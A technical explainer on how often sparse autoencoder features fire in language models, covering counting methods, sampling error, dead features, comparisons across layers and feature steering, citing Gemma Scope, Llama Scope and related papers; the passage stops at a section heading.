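# How often sparse autoencoder features fire, how this changes across layers, and what it means for steering

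## Sparse autoencoders, features and steering

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activity to make that activity readable. For every word or word fragment it processes, the language model computes a long list of numbers that means little to a human reader. The SAE rewrites that list as a short list of active "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Some features fire on a large share of all text, and others almost never fire. In steering, researchers strengthen or suppress a feature while the model runs and watch how the output changes.

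### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes each token's vector separately.

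Each sublayer adds its output to the vector rather than overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream, and all later layers read from it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the residual stream as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with later ones. Steering can work because a change to the residual stream at layer 12, for example, reaches every layer above it. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

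### Why single neurons are hard to read

Interpreting a model by studying its neurons, the individual units of its MLPs, mostly fails because a typical neuron fires in several unrelated contexts, a property called polysemanticity. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives the usual hypothesis about the cause, which is superposition. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction even when it has many more concepts than dimensions, though the concepts then interfere with each other somewhat. The interference stays low as long as few concepts are present at once, which is usually the case in text.

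If superposition is right, the units to interpret are directions in activation space, which need not line up with neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. They compared the activity of a random subset of features, from an SAE with about a million, with that of every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also had Claude 3 Opus write explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then predict their activity on new text from the explanations alone. The predictions were significantly better for the features.

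That is decent evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons, but weaker evidence that every feature means something. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) found about one feature in ten uninterpretable in a sample from its own SAEs, even though it examined the texts on which each feature fired most strongly, where a pattern is easiest to see.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

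An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ from the model and computes a much longer vector $f(x)$ with one entry per feature. The decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from those entries:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The SAE learns the matrices $W_{enc}$ and $W_{dec}$ and the offsets $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero and leaves none negative. The number of entries in $f(x)$ is the SAE's width. The narrower Llama Scope SAEs turn a vector of 4,096 numbers into one of about 32,000, of which around 50 are above zero. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of about 50 columns of $W_{dec}$, plus $b_{dec}$. Each column is the decoder direction of one feature, the vector that the feature contributes when it fires.

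Each feature has two vectors. Its row in the encoder determines when it fires, and its column in the decoder determines what it adds when it does. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, then let the two change separately during training. How often a feature fires depends on the encoder, whereas steering normally uses the decoder.

Training adjusts both halves to minimise a loss of the form

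$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises solutions that use many features, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the error. There is a trade-off between the two terms, since an SAE that can use more features per token can nearly always reconstruct the activation more accurately. There are three common ways of enforcing sparsity.

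- The L1 penalty uses the sum of the feature activations as $S$, together with the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.
- TopK has no penalty. It keeps the $K$ largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it. The penalty $S$ is then simply the number of active features.

The L1 penalty depends on the size of an activation as well as its presence, so the SAE learns to underestimate how strongly features are active. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains why a threshold helps. Suppose the encoder's raw score for a feature is high when the feature is present and low, but not always negative, when it is absent. ReLU lets the low positive scores through as false positives. Lowering the encoder's offset would remove them, but it would also shrink the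 genuine activations. A threshold removes the false positives without changing the scores above it. A sharp cut-off provides no useful gradient for training, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues use an approximate gradient in a narrow window around the threshold.

These details affect any count of how often features fire. In an SAE without a threshold, faint activations count as firing. Under strict TopK, a feature can fail to fire on a token just because $K$ others were stronger.

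Lieberum and colleagues call the units of an SAE "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the language model itself supposedly represents. The distinction is fair, since an SAE may split one concept over several units or learn units that match no concept. Here, "feature" means a unit of the SAE, whether or not it matches a human concept.

### Frequency, and the words for its extremes

The activation frequency of feature $i$ is the share of tokens on which its activation is above zero. Over a corpus of $N$ tokens with activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$,

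$$p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the feature fires on token $t$ and 0 if it does not. Some papers call the same quantity density. Counting across features on one token, instead of across tokens for one feature, gives the L0 of the SAE, the average number of features active on a token (which makes the average frequency L0 divided by width).

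A dense feature fires on more than 10% of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) uses this cut-off, as do He and colleagues, who call such features "ultra-active" and aim to keep them below 2% of the dictionary. Rajamanoharan and colleagues count the features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and, as a looser criterion, those that fire on more than 1%. Even in their least sparse SAEs, fewer than 0.06% of features fired on more than 10% of tokens, or fewer than 80 features in a dictionary of 131,000.

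Rare features have no such convention. A rare feature fires on far fewer tokens than the average feature in its SAE, but how many fewer varies between studies, so "rare" means little without a number.

Dead features are those that never fire on a given sample of tokens, so the number found depends on the sample's size. Templeton et al. call a feature dead if it doesn't fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the features were dead in their SAE with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. He et al. count a feature as inactive after 100,000 tokens without firing, and they regard a share of about 10% as satisfactory. A feature that fires on one token in a million should fire about ten times in the larger sample. It would have roughly a 90% chance of not firing in the smaller one, where it would be counted as inactive even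 though it is only rare.

### The public collections

Training SAEs for every layer of a large model takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use collections that others have released. Two of these, Gemma Scope from Google DeepMind and Llama Scope from a group led from Fudan University, provide most of the evidence on how often features fire and how this changes across layers.

| | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope |
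|---|---|---|
| Language models | Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and 9B (42 layers), with three layers of the 27B model | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
| Places in each layer | Attention output, MLP output, residual stream | The same three, plus transcoders |
| Widths | About 16,000 to 1 million | About 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Sparsity method | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to a threshold after training |
| L0 | Several values for each place and width | About 50 |
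| Number of SAEs | Over 400, or over 2,000 counting every sparsity level | 256 |

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing the vector it is given. The conversion in the Llama Scope column changes the number of active features per token from exactly 50 to 50 on average, so whether a feature fires no longer depends on the other features.

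Gemma Scope does not offer every SAE width at every layer. For Gemma 2 2B, only the widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 features are available at every layer, and the million-feature SAEs are available only at layers 5, 12 and 19 (counting from zero). Nearly all the SAEs are for the base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, except for those at three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B model. Anyone who steers a chat model with the base-model SAEs assumes that their features also apply to the chat model.

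Google has released a successor, Gemma Scope 2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* describes it as covering the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Steering with a feature

The simplest way to steer is to add a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream. Write $h$ for the residual-stream vector at the chosen layer, $d$ for the decoder direction and $\alpha$ for a strength that the experimenter picks:

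$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

The model then continues from $h'$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes in the opposite direction. Many SAEs, including those in both public collections, scale every decoder direction to length 1, so $\alpha$ measures the size of the push.

Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a chosen value $c$, whatever the encoder computed. Templeton and colleagues do this by splitting the residual stream into the SAE's reconstruction and the error that the reconstruction leaves. They change one feature in the reconstruction, put the error back unchanged and let the model run on. The error has to go back because it is large: their SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the remainder could approach a third of it. The arithmetic of clamping comes down to

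$$h' = h + (c - f_i(h))\,d$$

so the size of the push depends on how active the feature already was. Ablation is the special case $c = 0$, which subtracts whatever the feature was contributing.

How much these operations differ depends on how often the feature fires. On a token where the feature does not fire, clamping to $c$ is the same as adding $c\,d$, and ablation does nothing. So for a feature that fires on one token in ten thousand, adding and clamping are nearly the same on ordinary text, and ablation rarely has an effect. For a feature that fires on 40% of tokens, all three can differ a good deal.

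The best-known demonstration of steering uses a feature that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its observed maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet described itself as the bridge. Another of their features fires on many kinds of error in computer code, but not on typos in English prose. When they clamped this feature to three times its maximum, the model produced an error message for bug-free code. When they clamped it to minus five times its maximum, the model predicted the output of buggy code as if the bug weren't there.

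These are hand-picked cases, and Templeton and colleagues did not rigorously compare features with other ways of steering. They report that interesting effects usually required feature values outside the range observed in the SAE's training data, so a steered model is often in a state that ordinary text would not produce.

### The claim about frequency, depth and control

A common summary ties these ideas together. Early layers, it runs, hold frequent features that track syntax, deep layers hold rare features that stand for particular tasks or topics, and the rare ones make better handles for steering. The summary bundles three claims:

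1. Features fire more often in early layers than in deep ones.
2. Frequent features track form, such as position, word class or formatting, and rare features track content.
3. Steering with a rare feature works better than steering with a frequent one.

Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, frequent features might track form and rare ones content within every layer, while the mix of frequencies stayed the same across layers. Combining the claims has some initial appeal because Sun and colleagues describe a progression from structural signals in early layers to semantic ones in the middle. However, they studied only dense features, and they found signals tied to the model's output in the last layers.

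They also require different evidence. Counting is enough for the first, provided the counts are comparable between layers. The second requires human raters or language models to judge what features mean. The third requires interventions, because the texts on which a feature fires cannot show what happens when someone switches it on. As Templeton and colleagues point out, a feature could respond consistently to something in the text and still have no function in the model.

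## Measuring how often features fire

All three claims compare frequent features with rare ones, so all three depend on a count. The counting procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a corpus.
2. Decide what to do with special tokens.
3. Run the language model and the SAE over the corpus.
4. For each feature, count the tokens on which it fires and divide by the number of tokens.
5. Plot the base-10 logarithm of the frequencies as a histogram.

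Each step involves a choice, and some of these choices can change a feature's frequency tenfold or more.

### Choosing a corpus

A feature has no frequency of its own, only a frequency on some body of text. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer and examined a feature that fires mainly on Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Those two numbers are enough to work out what another corpus would do to its frequency. If the feature fires on a share $s$ of all Arabic tokens, its overall frequency is

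$$p = \frac{0.0013\,s}{0.81} \approx 0.0016\,s$$

On purely Arabic text the frequency would be $s$, about 620 times as high. On text without Arabic, only the other 19% of its firings would remain, and the frequency would fall to about a fifth of $p$. So the same feature can be one of the most frequent in its SAE or one of the rarest, depending on the text.

Researchers usually measure how often features fire on text like the SAE's training data. Llama Scope (He et al.) trained its SAEs on SlimPajama, a public mix of web pages, code, books and papers, and evaluated them on 50 million further tokens from the same mix. Outsiders cannot do this for Gemma Scope, because Google has not released the training text. Sun and colleagues took their Gemma Scope frequencies from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. For the SAEs they trained themselves, they counted on 100 million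 tokens of C4, a web corpus, but had trained them on a different one. The mismatch is probably mild, but it means the two sets of frequencies are not strictly comparable.

An unfamiliar corpus can also change how many features fire in total. He et al. trained their autoencoders on documents cut to 1,024 tokens. When they moved to documents of 8,192 tokens, L0 rose from 50 to 55, so the average feature fired about 10% more often just because the texts were longer. L0 did not rise significantly on chat transcripts run through the instruction-tuned version of Llama, except at the last layer. Even when L0 is stable, though, individual features can fire much more or less often. For example, a feature for computer code will fire less on small talk.

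Document length matters most for features that track position. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that in every SAE examined for GPT-2 small, one of the two most frequent features fires more and more as the context goes on, and is active on about 40% of tokens. Measuring such a feature on short snippets would probably give a lower figure.

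### Special tokens

Most models expect a BOS token at the start of each document. This token carries no text, and the model's vector at the first position differs sharply from those at other positions. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the residual-stream vector at the first position was more than ten times as long as at other positions, except in the earliest layers and the last one. An encoder's raw scores grow with the length of the vector, while its offsets and thresholds stay fixed, so such a long vector can make many features fire at once.

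He and colleagues put a BOS token in front of every document but excluded it and the end-of-text token from SAE training. A frequency count that includes the BOS token therefore includes vectors that the SAE never learned to reconstruct. A feature that fires only on the BOS token has a frequency of about 0.1% in documents of 1,024 tokens and 0.8% in prompts of 128 tokens.

Padding tokens, which fill up the shorter documents in a batch, cause the opposite problem if they stay in the denominator, because they lower the measured frequency of every feature that fires on real text. The same rule on special tokens has to apply to both the firing count and the token total.

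### Running the model and counting

The model has to run on whole documents, since its vector for a token depends on the text before it. The SAE then encodes each vector from the layer and place it was trained on. Memory is rarely a problem because the count needs only one running total per feature and one for the tokens.

Scaling is easier to get wrong. Before training, He and colleagues rescaled the activations to a standard average length. They then folded that factor into the weights, so the released SAEs work on Llama's activations as they are. Some other SAEs need rescaled input. If they are given raw activations, their features will fire too often or too rarely, and the output won't look obviously wrong.

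The standard count includes every activation above zero. A stricter count includes only activations above some threshold $\tau$, which can only lower the frequency but can also change what it measures. For example, 25% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature is barely active are Arabic, compared with 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. Counting only activations above 5 therefore comes close to measuring how often the feature detects Arabic script, while counting every activation above zero includes a fair amount of other text.

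Gao and colleagues describe a more extreme case, a dense GPT-2 feature that fires on about 30% of tokens. Its large values, mostly between 14.6 and 14.8, occur only at the first token of a context. Its other activations are much weaker and follow no pattern they could interpret. If only activations above 10 counted as firing, the feature would fire about once per context.

A higher threshold is hard to choose because activations differ in scale between features and between layers. A value of 5 may be faint for one feature and close to the maximum for another. A threshold of zero avoids this choice, but in an SAE with an L1 penalty it lets faint activations inflate the count. In a comparison by He and colleagues, TopK SAEs with an L0 of about 50 reconstructed their input at least as well as L1 SAEs with an L0 of about 150. At equal width, the average feature in the L1 SAEs therefore fires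 about three times as often, with no gain in accuracy.

### Why average frequency equals L0 divided by width

Imagine the counts as a table with one row per token and one column per feature, with a 1 wherever a feature fires and a 0 everywhere else. The average of a column is the frequency of that feature. The sum of a row is the number of features active on that token. Adding up the columns and adding up the rows must give the same total, so for an SAE with $M$ features and a corpus of $N$ tokens

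$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_t) > 0] = L_0$$

The inner sum on the right is the number of features active on token $t$, and its average over tokens is L0 by definition. Dividing by the number of features gives the average frequency:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{L_0}{M}$$

For the narrower Llama Scope SAEs this is 50/32,768, or about 0.15%. For the wider ones it is 50/131,072, or about 0.04%.

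The result holds for any SAE on any data, so it provides a simple test of counting code. If the measured average differs from the expected one, the code has a bug. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports this check for an SAE with 4,096 features, of which 32 are active at a time. The measured average matched the expected 32/4,096, or 0.78%.

The frequency histograms of the wider Llama Scope SAEs lie further to the left because the same 50 firings per token are spread over four times as many features. The average frequency must therefore fall to a quarter, a shift of 0.6 on a base-10 logarithmic axis. He and colleagues describe this shift as expected for the same reason. Gao and colleagues also found that the most common frequency falls as an SAE gets wider with $K$ fixed.

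The average frequency would have fallen to a quarter even if the extra features had all been noise, so the shift alone is not evidence that wider SAEs learn more specific concepts. They may well do so, but the evidence comes from looking at what the features respond to. For example, He et al. found a feature for Brexit in a wide SAE, where the closest match in the narrower SAEs was a general feature for historical movements.

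It is hard to tell from a feature's frequency alone whether it is rare, because the average depends heavily on L0 and width. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs of a new design with a conventional one, using 4,096 features of which 64 are active at a time, so the average frequency is about 1.6%. Features without a close match in the conventional SAE had median frequencies of 0.8% to 1.0%, compared with 2.5% or more for those with a match. In the narrower Llama Scope SAEs, however, a feature that fired on 0.8% of tokens would be about five times as frequent as the average.

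The average also doesn't show how firings are distributed across features. An SAE could reach an L0 of 50 by using the same 50 features on every token and leaving the rest dead. Its average frequency would still be 0.15%, but every feature would fire on either all tokens or none. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) therefore tracks two quantities during training: the number of features active per input, and the share of features that have not fired in the last 10 million token occurrences. That share stayed below 0.025%, so nearly the whole dictionary remained in use.

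### How many tokens are enough

A measured frequency is an estimate from a sample. If a feature with true frequency $p$ fires independently on each of $N$ tokens, it fires $Np$ times on average, and the typical relative error of the estimate is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. A hundred firings therefore give the frequency to within about 10%. The chance of seeing no firing at all is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-Np}$$

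| True frequency | Expected firings in 100,000 tokens | Chance of no firing in 100,000 tokens | Tokens needed for about 100 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 150 | practically zero | 67,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 0.005% | 1 million |
| 0.001% | 1 | 37% | 10 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.1 | 90% | 100 million |

A sample of 100,000 tokens is therefore plenty for the average feature of a narrow Llama Scope SAE but far too small for the rarest ones. If a feature never fires in such a sample, we can only put an upper bound on its frequency. Setting $e^{-Np}$ to 5% gives $p$ of about $3/N$, so with 95% confidence the frequency is below 0.003%. The feature could be dead, or it could fire on thousands of tokens in every billion. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as alive if it fires at least once in 128,000 tokens, so a feature that fails this test may also just be rare.

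These figures are optimistic because firings are not independent. A document about Brexit, for example, contains many tokens about Brexit. He and colleagues note that activations from the same document are highly correlated, so they shuffle them for training. Sun and colleagues found dense features that stay on for long unbroken stretches of text.

Suppose a topic comes up in one document out of 1,000, and its feature fires on 1% of the tokens there. The feature's overall frequency is 0.001%, as in the third row of the table. A sample of 100,000 tokens contains only about 98 documents of 1,024 tokens, and the chance that none of them covers the topic is about 91%. If firings were independent, the chance of seeing none would be only 37%. If one document does cover the topic, the feature fires about ten times and its measured frequency is about 0.01%, ten times too high, so a sample of this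 size almost never gives an accurate estimate.

Sampling more documents improves the estimate more than taking more tokens from each one. For SAE training, Bricken and colleagues took only 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts, and the same approach suits counting. The result can be checked by splitting the sample in half and comparing each feature's frequency in the two halves, as *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* does. The halves need to contain different documents, or clustering within documents will affect both in the same way and their agreement will make the frequencies look more reliable than they are.

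### Counting prompts instead of tokens

Some studies count the share of prompts in which a feature fires at least once. This gives much larger numbers. For a feature that fires independently on a share $p$ of tokens, the share of prompts of $n$ tokens in which it fires is

$$q = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1% and prompts are 100 tokens long, $q$ is about 63%. The average feature of a narrow Llama Scope SAE fires on 0.15% of tokens, so it would fire in about 14% of such prompts. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens would fire in practically all 1,000-token prompts.

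Clustering also affects $q$, which is lowest when a feature fires on every token of a few prompts and nowhere else, giving $q = p$. It is highest when the feature never fires twice in the same prompt, giving $q = np$, up to a maximum of 100%. A feature with a token-level frequency of 1% could therefore appear in anywhere from 1% to 100% of 100-token prompts. A topic feature would probably be near the lower end of this range, and a feature for a common punctuation mark near the upper end.

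The right count depends on the question. Prompt-level frequency is useful for asking whether a text involves some subject at all. Token-level frequency adds up to L0 across features and determines on how many tokens ablating a feature changes anything. Mixing the two counts leads to errors, and so does comparing prompt-level frequencies between sets of prompts with different lengths. If the prompts in one set are twice as long, nearly every feature will appear more common in it.

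*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the features behind a model's assistant persona, keeps only features that fire in a large enough share of samples at certain tokens. For tokens that occur once per sample, the minimum share is 40%. The words "you" and "I" occur about twice on average in the samples that contain them, and the study takes the largest value across these occurrences. That makes it easier for a feature to pass, so the minimum for these words is 60%. This adjustment is about right, because a feature that fires independently on 40% of occurrences would fire at least once in roughly 63% of samples with two occurrences, and in about 70% with the slightly higher average for "I".

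### Reading the histogram

Feature frequencies in one SAE can range from above 10% of tokens to below one in a million, so a histogram with a linear axis would put nearly all features in a single bar. On a base-10 logarithmic axis, −1 means 10% of tokens, −3 means 0.1% and −5 means 0.001%.

Two effects at the left edge of the plot come from the method rather than the SAE. A feature that never fired has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so it must be left out or put at an arbitrary position. The lowest nonzero frequency you can measure with $N$ tokens is $1/N$, and because firing counts are whole numbers, they can produce separate spikes in this region. With 100,000 tokens, a feature that fired once lands at −5, one that fired twice at −4.7 and one that fired three times at −4.5, with nothing in between.

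Further right, a well-trained SAE usually has one broad hump. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithms of the frequencies roughly follow a normal distribution, which puts the average frequency above the median. The average is about twice the median if the hump's standard deviation is half a unit on the base-10 logarithmic axis, and about 14 times the median if it is a full unit. Most features therefore fire less often than average, and a few frequent ones account for a large part of L0.

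He et al. use the histogram to catch training problems early. Too many frequent features suggest that the SAE will be hard to interpret, and too many that hardly ever fire suggest that the sparsity constraint is too strict. Based on experience, they set a limit of about 10% of features being inactive over 100,000 tokens. These inactive features include very rare ones as well as training failures, and the authors would accept a higher percentage in larger SAEs.

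Their other limit is that under 2% of features can be dense, meaning that they fire on more than 10% of tokens. Any finished Llama Scope SAE will meet this limit on its training distribution, however badly training went. It has only 50 active features per token (an L0 of 50), and each dense feature adds more than 0.1 firings per token, so fewer than 500 features can be dense. That is 1.5% of the narrow dictionary and 0.4% of the wide one. The limit can only matter earlier in training, since He and colleagues start with 4,096 active features per token and reduce the number to 50 over the first tenth of the steps.

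An SAE can have good L0 and reconstruction accuracy even when its histogram shows too many high-frequency features. In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a collection of informal research notes, researchers replaced the L1 penalty with one that does not shrink strong activations. The new SAEs had a better trade-off between L0 and accuracy, but their features were much harder to interpret. The researchers traced this to a larger number of high-frequency features, some of them active on over 10% of tokens.

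### The very-low-frequency cluster

Histograms for early SAEs often had a separate hump on the far left. One from Bricken and colleagues has peaks near −7 and −5. They called the left group the "ultralow density cluster" and had the impression that almost none of its features made sense, while almost all of the others did. They called the right group the "high density" cluster, although a feature at −5 fires on only one token in 100,000. Many features in this cluster would count as inactive under the Llama Scope test.

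Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found the same thing on a larger scale. He trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the MLP activations of another one-layer model. No feature was dead, but about 60% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. When he removed all of these, the share of the layer's contribution to prediction that the SAE recovered fell only from 92% to 91%.

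The rare features nearly all had almost the same encoder direction. For 97.5% of them, its cosine similarity with the group's average was above 0.95, where 1 means an identical direction. Their decoder directions had little in common. On one input, 95% of the rare features fired together, so a single odd text could move thousands of features in the histogram at once. The shared encoder direction reappeared when Nanda retrained the SAE from a different random starting point, which made him suspect that it reflected something real in the model. When he forced the features away from that direction, they aligned with a new shared one.

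A few months later Anthropic offered an explanation. Features that never find a useful decoder direction only make the reconstruction worse when they fire, so training pushes them to fire less. In these SAEs, features could do that by putting weight on neurons that are always weakly active. The SAE subtracts a fixed offset from its input, and the resulting near-constant values can act as an extra negative bias. All the failing features could use this method, so they ended up pointing the same way. On this account, the cluster is a by-product of the L1 penalty, which kills features before they become useful. The note is explicitly preliminary, but it fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that longer training killed more of these features.

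He and colleagues, who use TopK, report that dead features were rarely a problem. The cluster still matters for anyone who sorts features by frequency, because a test for dead features does not catch it. Nanda's SAE would have passed such a test perfectly even though more than half of its features did almost nothing. Failed features and features for rare concepts can fire at similar frequencies, so frequency alone cannot separate them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features that do not reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random seed fire less often on average than those that do.

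### SAEs with the same L0

SAEs with the same L0 and width have the same average firing frequency, but the distribution of frequencies still depends on how each SAE was trained. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) compared three kinds of SAE on GPT-2 small, all with an L0 of 32. The first is an ordinary TopK SAE. The second, a gradient-trained SAE, also keeps 32 features per token, but favors those whose removal is estimated from gradients to change the model's prediction error most. The third, an end-to-end SAE, is trained to preserve the model's output probabilities instead of its activations.

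| SAE | Median activation frequency at an L0 of 32 |
|---|---|
| Gradient-trained | 0.24% |
| TopK | 0.43% |
| End-to-end | 1.10% |

The medians differ by a factor of more than four, so L0 is a poor guide to how often a typical feature fires. The gradient-trained SAE has the lowest median and fewer features above 1% of tokens, but more above 10%. These results are consistent because all the features together average 32 firings per token. Ten features that each fire on 30% of tokens account for three of those firings on average, which leaves fewer for the rest.

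The exact figures are somewhat doubtful. Olmo and colleagues calculated them from a sample of features, and the end-to-end median of 1.10% is too high for the SAEs they describe elsewhere in the paper. Those have 15,360 features, of which 29% are dead in the end-to-end version, leaving about 10,900. If half of these fired on at least 1.1% of tokens, they alone would produce about 60 firings per token, nearly twice the total of 32. A median of 1.10% is possible only with about 5,800 live features or fewer. Either the SAE in this comparison was much narrower, or the sample contained too many features that fire often. The ranking of the three designs may still hold.

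## Comparing frequency between layers

The first of the three claims is that features fire more often in early layers than in deep ones. The most complete layer-by-layer count shows no steady fall in frequency with depth. But each layer has its own SAE, so a difference between two counts can come from the SAEs as easily as from the language model. How strongly this result counts against the claim depends on what a fair comparison requires.

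### Equal width and equal L0

Average frequency is L0 divided by width, so SAEs with the same width and L0 have the same average frequency, whichever layer they are trained on. Llama Scope is close to this case because it uses the same widths at every layer and an L0 of about 50 throughout. Its narrower SAEs average about 0.15% at both layer 2 and layer 30. These averages match because of the training settings, so we can't infer anything about Llama from them.

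Only the shape of the distribution can differ. Suppose the logarithms of the frequencies follow a normal distribution at two layers, as Gao and colleagues found for their SAEs, but the hump is twice as wide at the second layer. With 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, the numbers come out roughly like this:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the hump (base-10 logarithm) | 0.5 | 1 |
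| Average frequency | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Median frequency | 0.08% | 0.01% |
| Features that fire on more than 10% of tokens | 0 or 1 | about 50 |

The median feature fires about one-seventh as often at layer B as at layer A, yet layer B also has many more dense features. Whether frequency falls or rises from A to B therefore depends on the statistic, so any claim about frequency and depth needs to be stated with the statistic used.

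The averages match only on text that resembles the training data. On chat transcripts, He and colleagues saw a significant rise in L0 only at the last layer. A count on those transcripts would therefore show more firing at that layer, even though the SAEs have matching settings. Measuring L0 on the corpus used for the count is safer than relying on the published figure.

Matching L0 can also hide differences between layers. If the activations at some layer take more features to describe, an SAE limited to 50 active features will leave more out, and the difference will appear in reconstruction error instead of frequency. The alternative is to match SAEs by reconstruction error and let L0 vary. The average frequency would then partly reflect the model, although it would still depend on how well each SAE was trained.

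### Unequal L0

The L0 values available in Gemma Scope do not match exactly between layers. *SLAM* (Harel-Canada and Sahai, 2026), which presents a method for watermarking text by steering, uses residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 features and reports their L0 as roughly 50 to 80.

Suppose the SAE at layer 5 has an L0 of 80 and the one at layer 20 has an L0 of 50, each with 16,384 features. The average feature then fires on 0.49% of tokens at layer 5 and 0.31% at layer 20. This drop of more than a third need not reflect any difference between the layers of the language model itself.

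The number of features above a fixed threshold also changes. If every frequency is 1.6 times as high at layer 5 as at layer 20, a feature that would fire on 7% of tokens at layer 20 would fire on 11% at layer 5 and count as dense only at layer 5. With the wider of the two humps in the table above, layer 5 would have about 110 dense features and layer 20 about 60.

A partial remedy is to divide each frequency by the average for its SAE:

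$$r_i = \frac{p_i\,M}{L_0}$$

where $M$ is the width. A feature with $r_i = 1$ fires as often as the average feature of its own SAE. This removes the difference in averages, but a larger L0 can also change which features the SAE learns, and no rescaling afterwards can undo that. It is better to pick SAEs with similar L0 in the first place.

### Dead features can imitate a trend

Comparing autoencoders of equal width can also mislead, because dead features count toward the width but never fire, and their number can vary a lot between layers. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace much of this variation to outliers in the model's activations, which are dimensions whose value is large and nearly the same on every token.

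Write $\mu$ for the average activation vector at a layer and $w$ for a feature's row in the encoder. Before training, when the offsets are zero, the feature's raw score on activation $x$ splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same on every token, and only the second depends on the text. Encoder rows initially point in random directions. If $\mu$ is large, features that point away from it have scores that stay below zero, so they never fire, while features that point along it fire on every token. Only features roughly perpendicular to $\mu$ respond to the input.

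Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem as $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. They derive the share of features whose score never rises above zero in a sample of 100,000 activations:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero for a $\gamma$ of 1, about 30% for a $\gamma$ of 8, and approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. TopK SAEs lose more features, because those most closely aligned with $\mu$ take the available places on every token. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features stuck below zero at the start of training and 0.89 with the share lost under TopK. Training can revive these features, but only slowly when $\gamma$ is high, because the SAE's offset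 first has to learn $\mu$.

In ESM3, a protein model, over 80% of features were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones, with identical SAE settings. Such a gap can distort frequency comparisons. For example, if an SAE has 8,192 features and 64 are active at a time, the average frequency across all features is 0.78% at every layer. Among live features, the average is 3.9% in a layer where 80% are dead and 0.98% in a layer where 20% are dead. If dead features were removed before comparing layers, frequency would appear to fall fourfold with depth.

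Language models seem to be less affected. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead features for every language model they tried, but they tested only one middle layer per model. In every kind of model, initializing the SAE's offset to the average activation prevented nearly all the dead features that outliers otherwise caused. Many public SAEs were trained without this step, so a comparison between layers should include the share of dead features at each layer.

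### One SAE for all layers is not a solution
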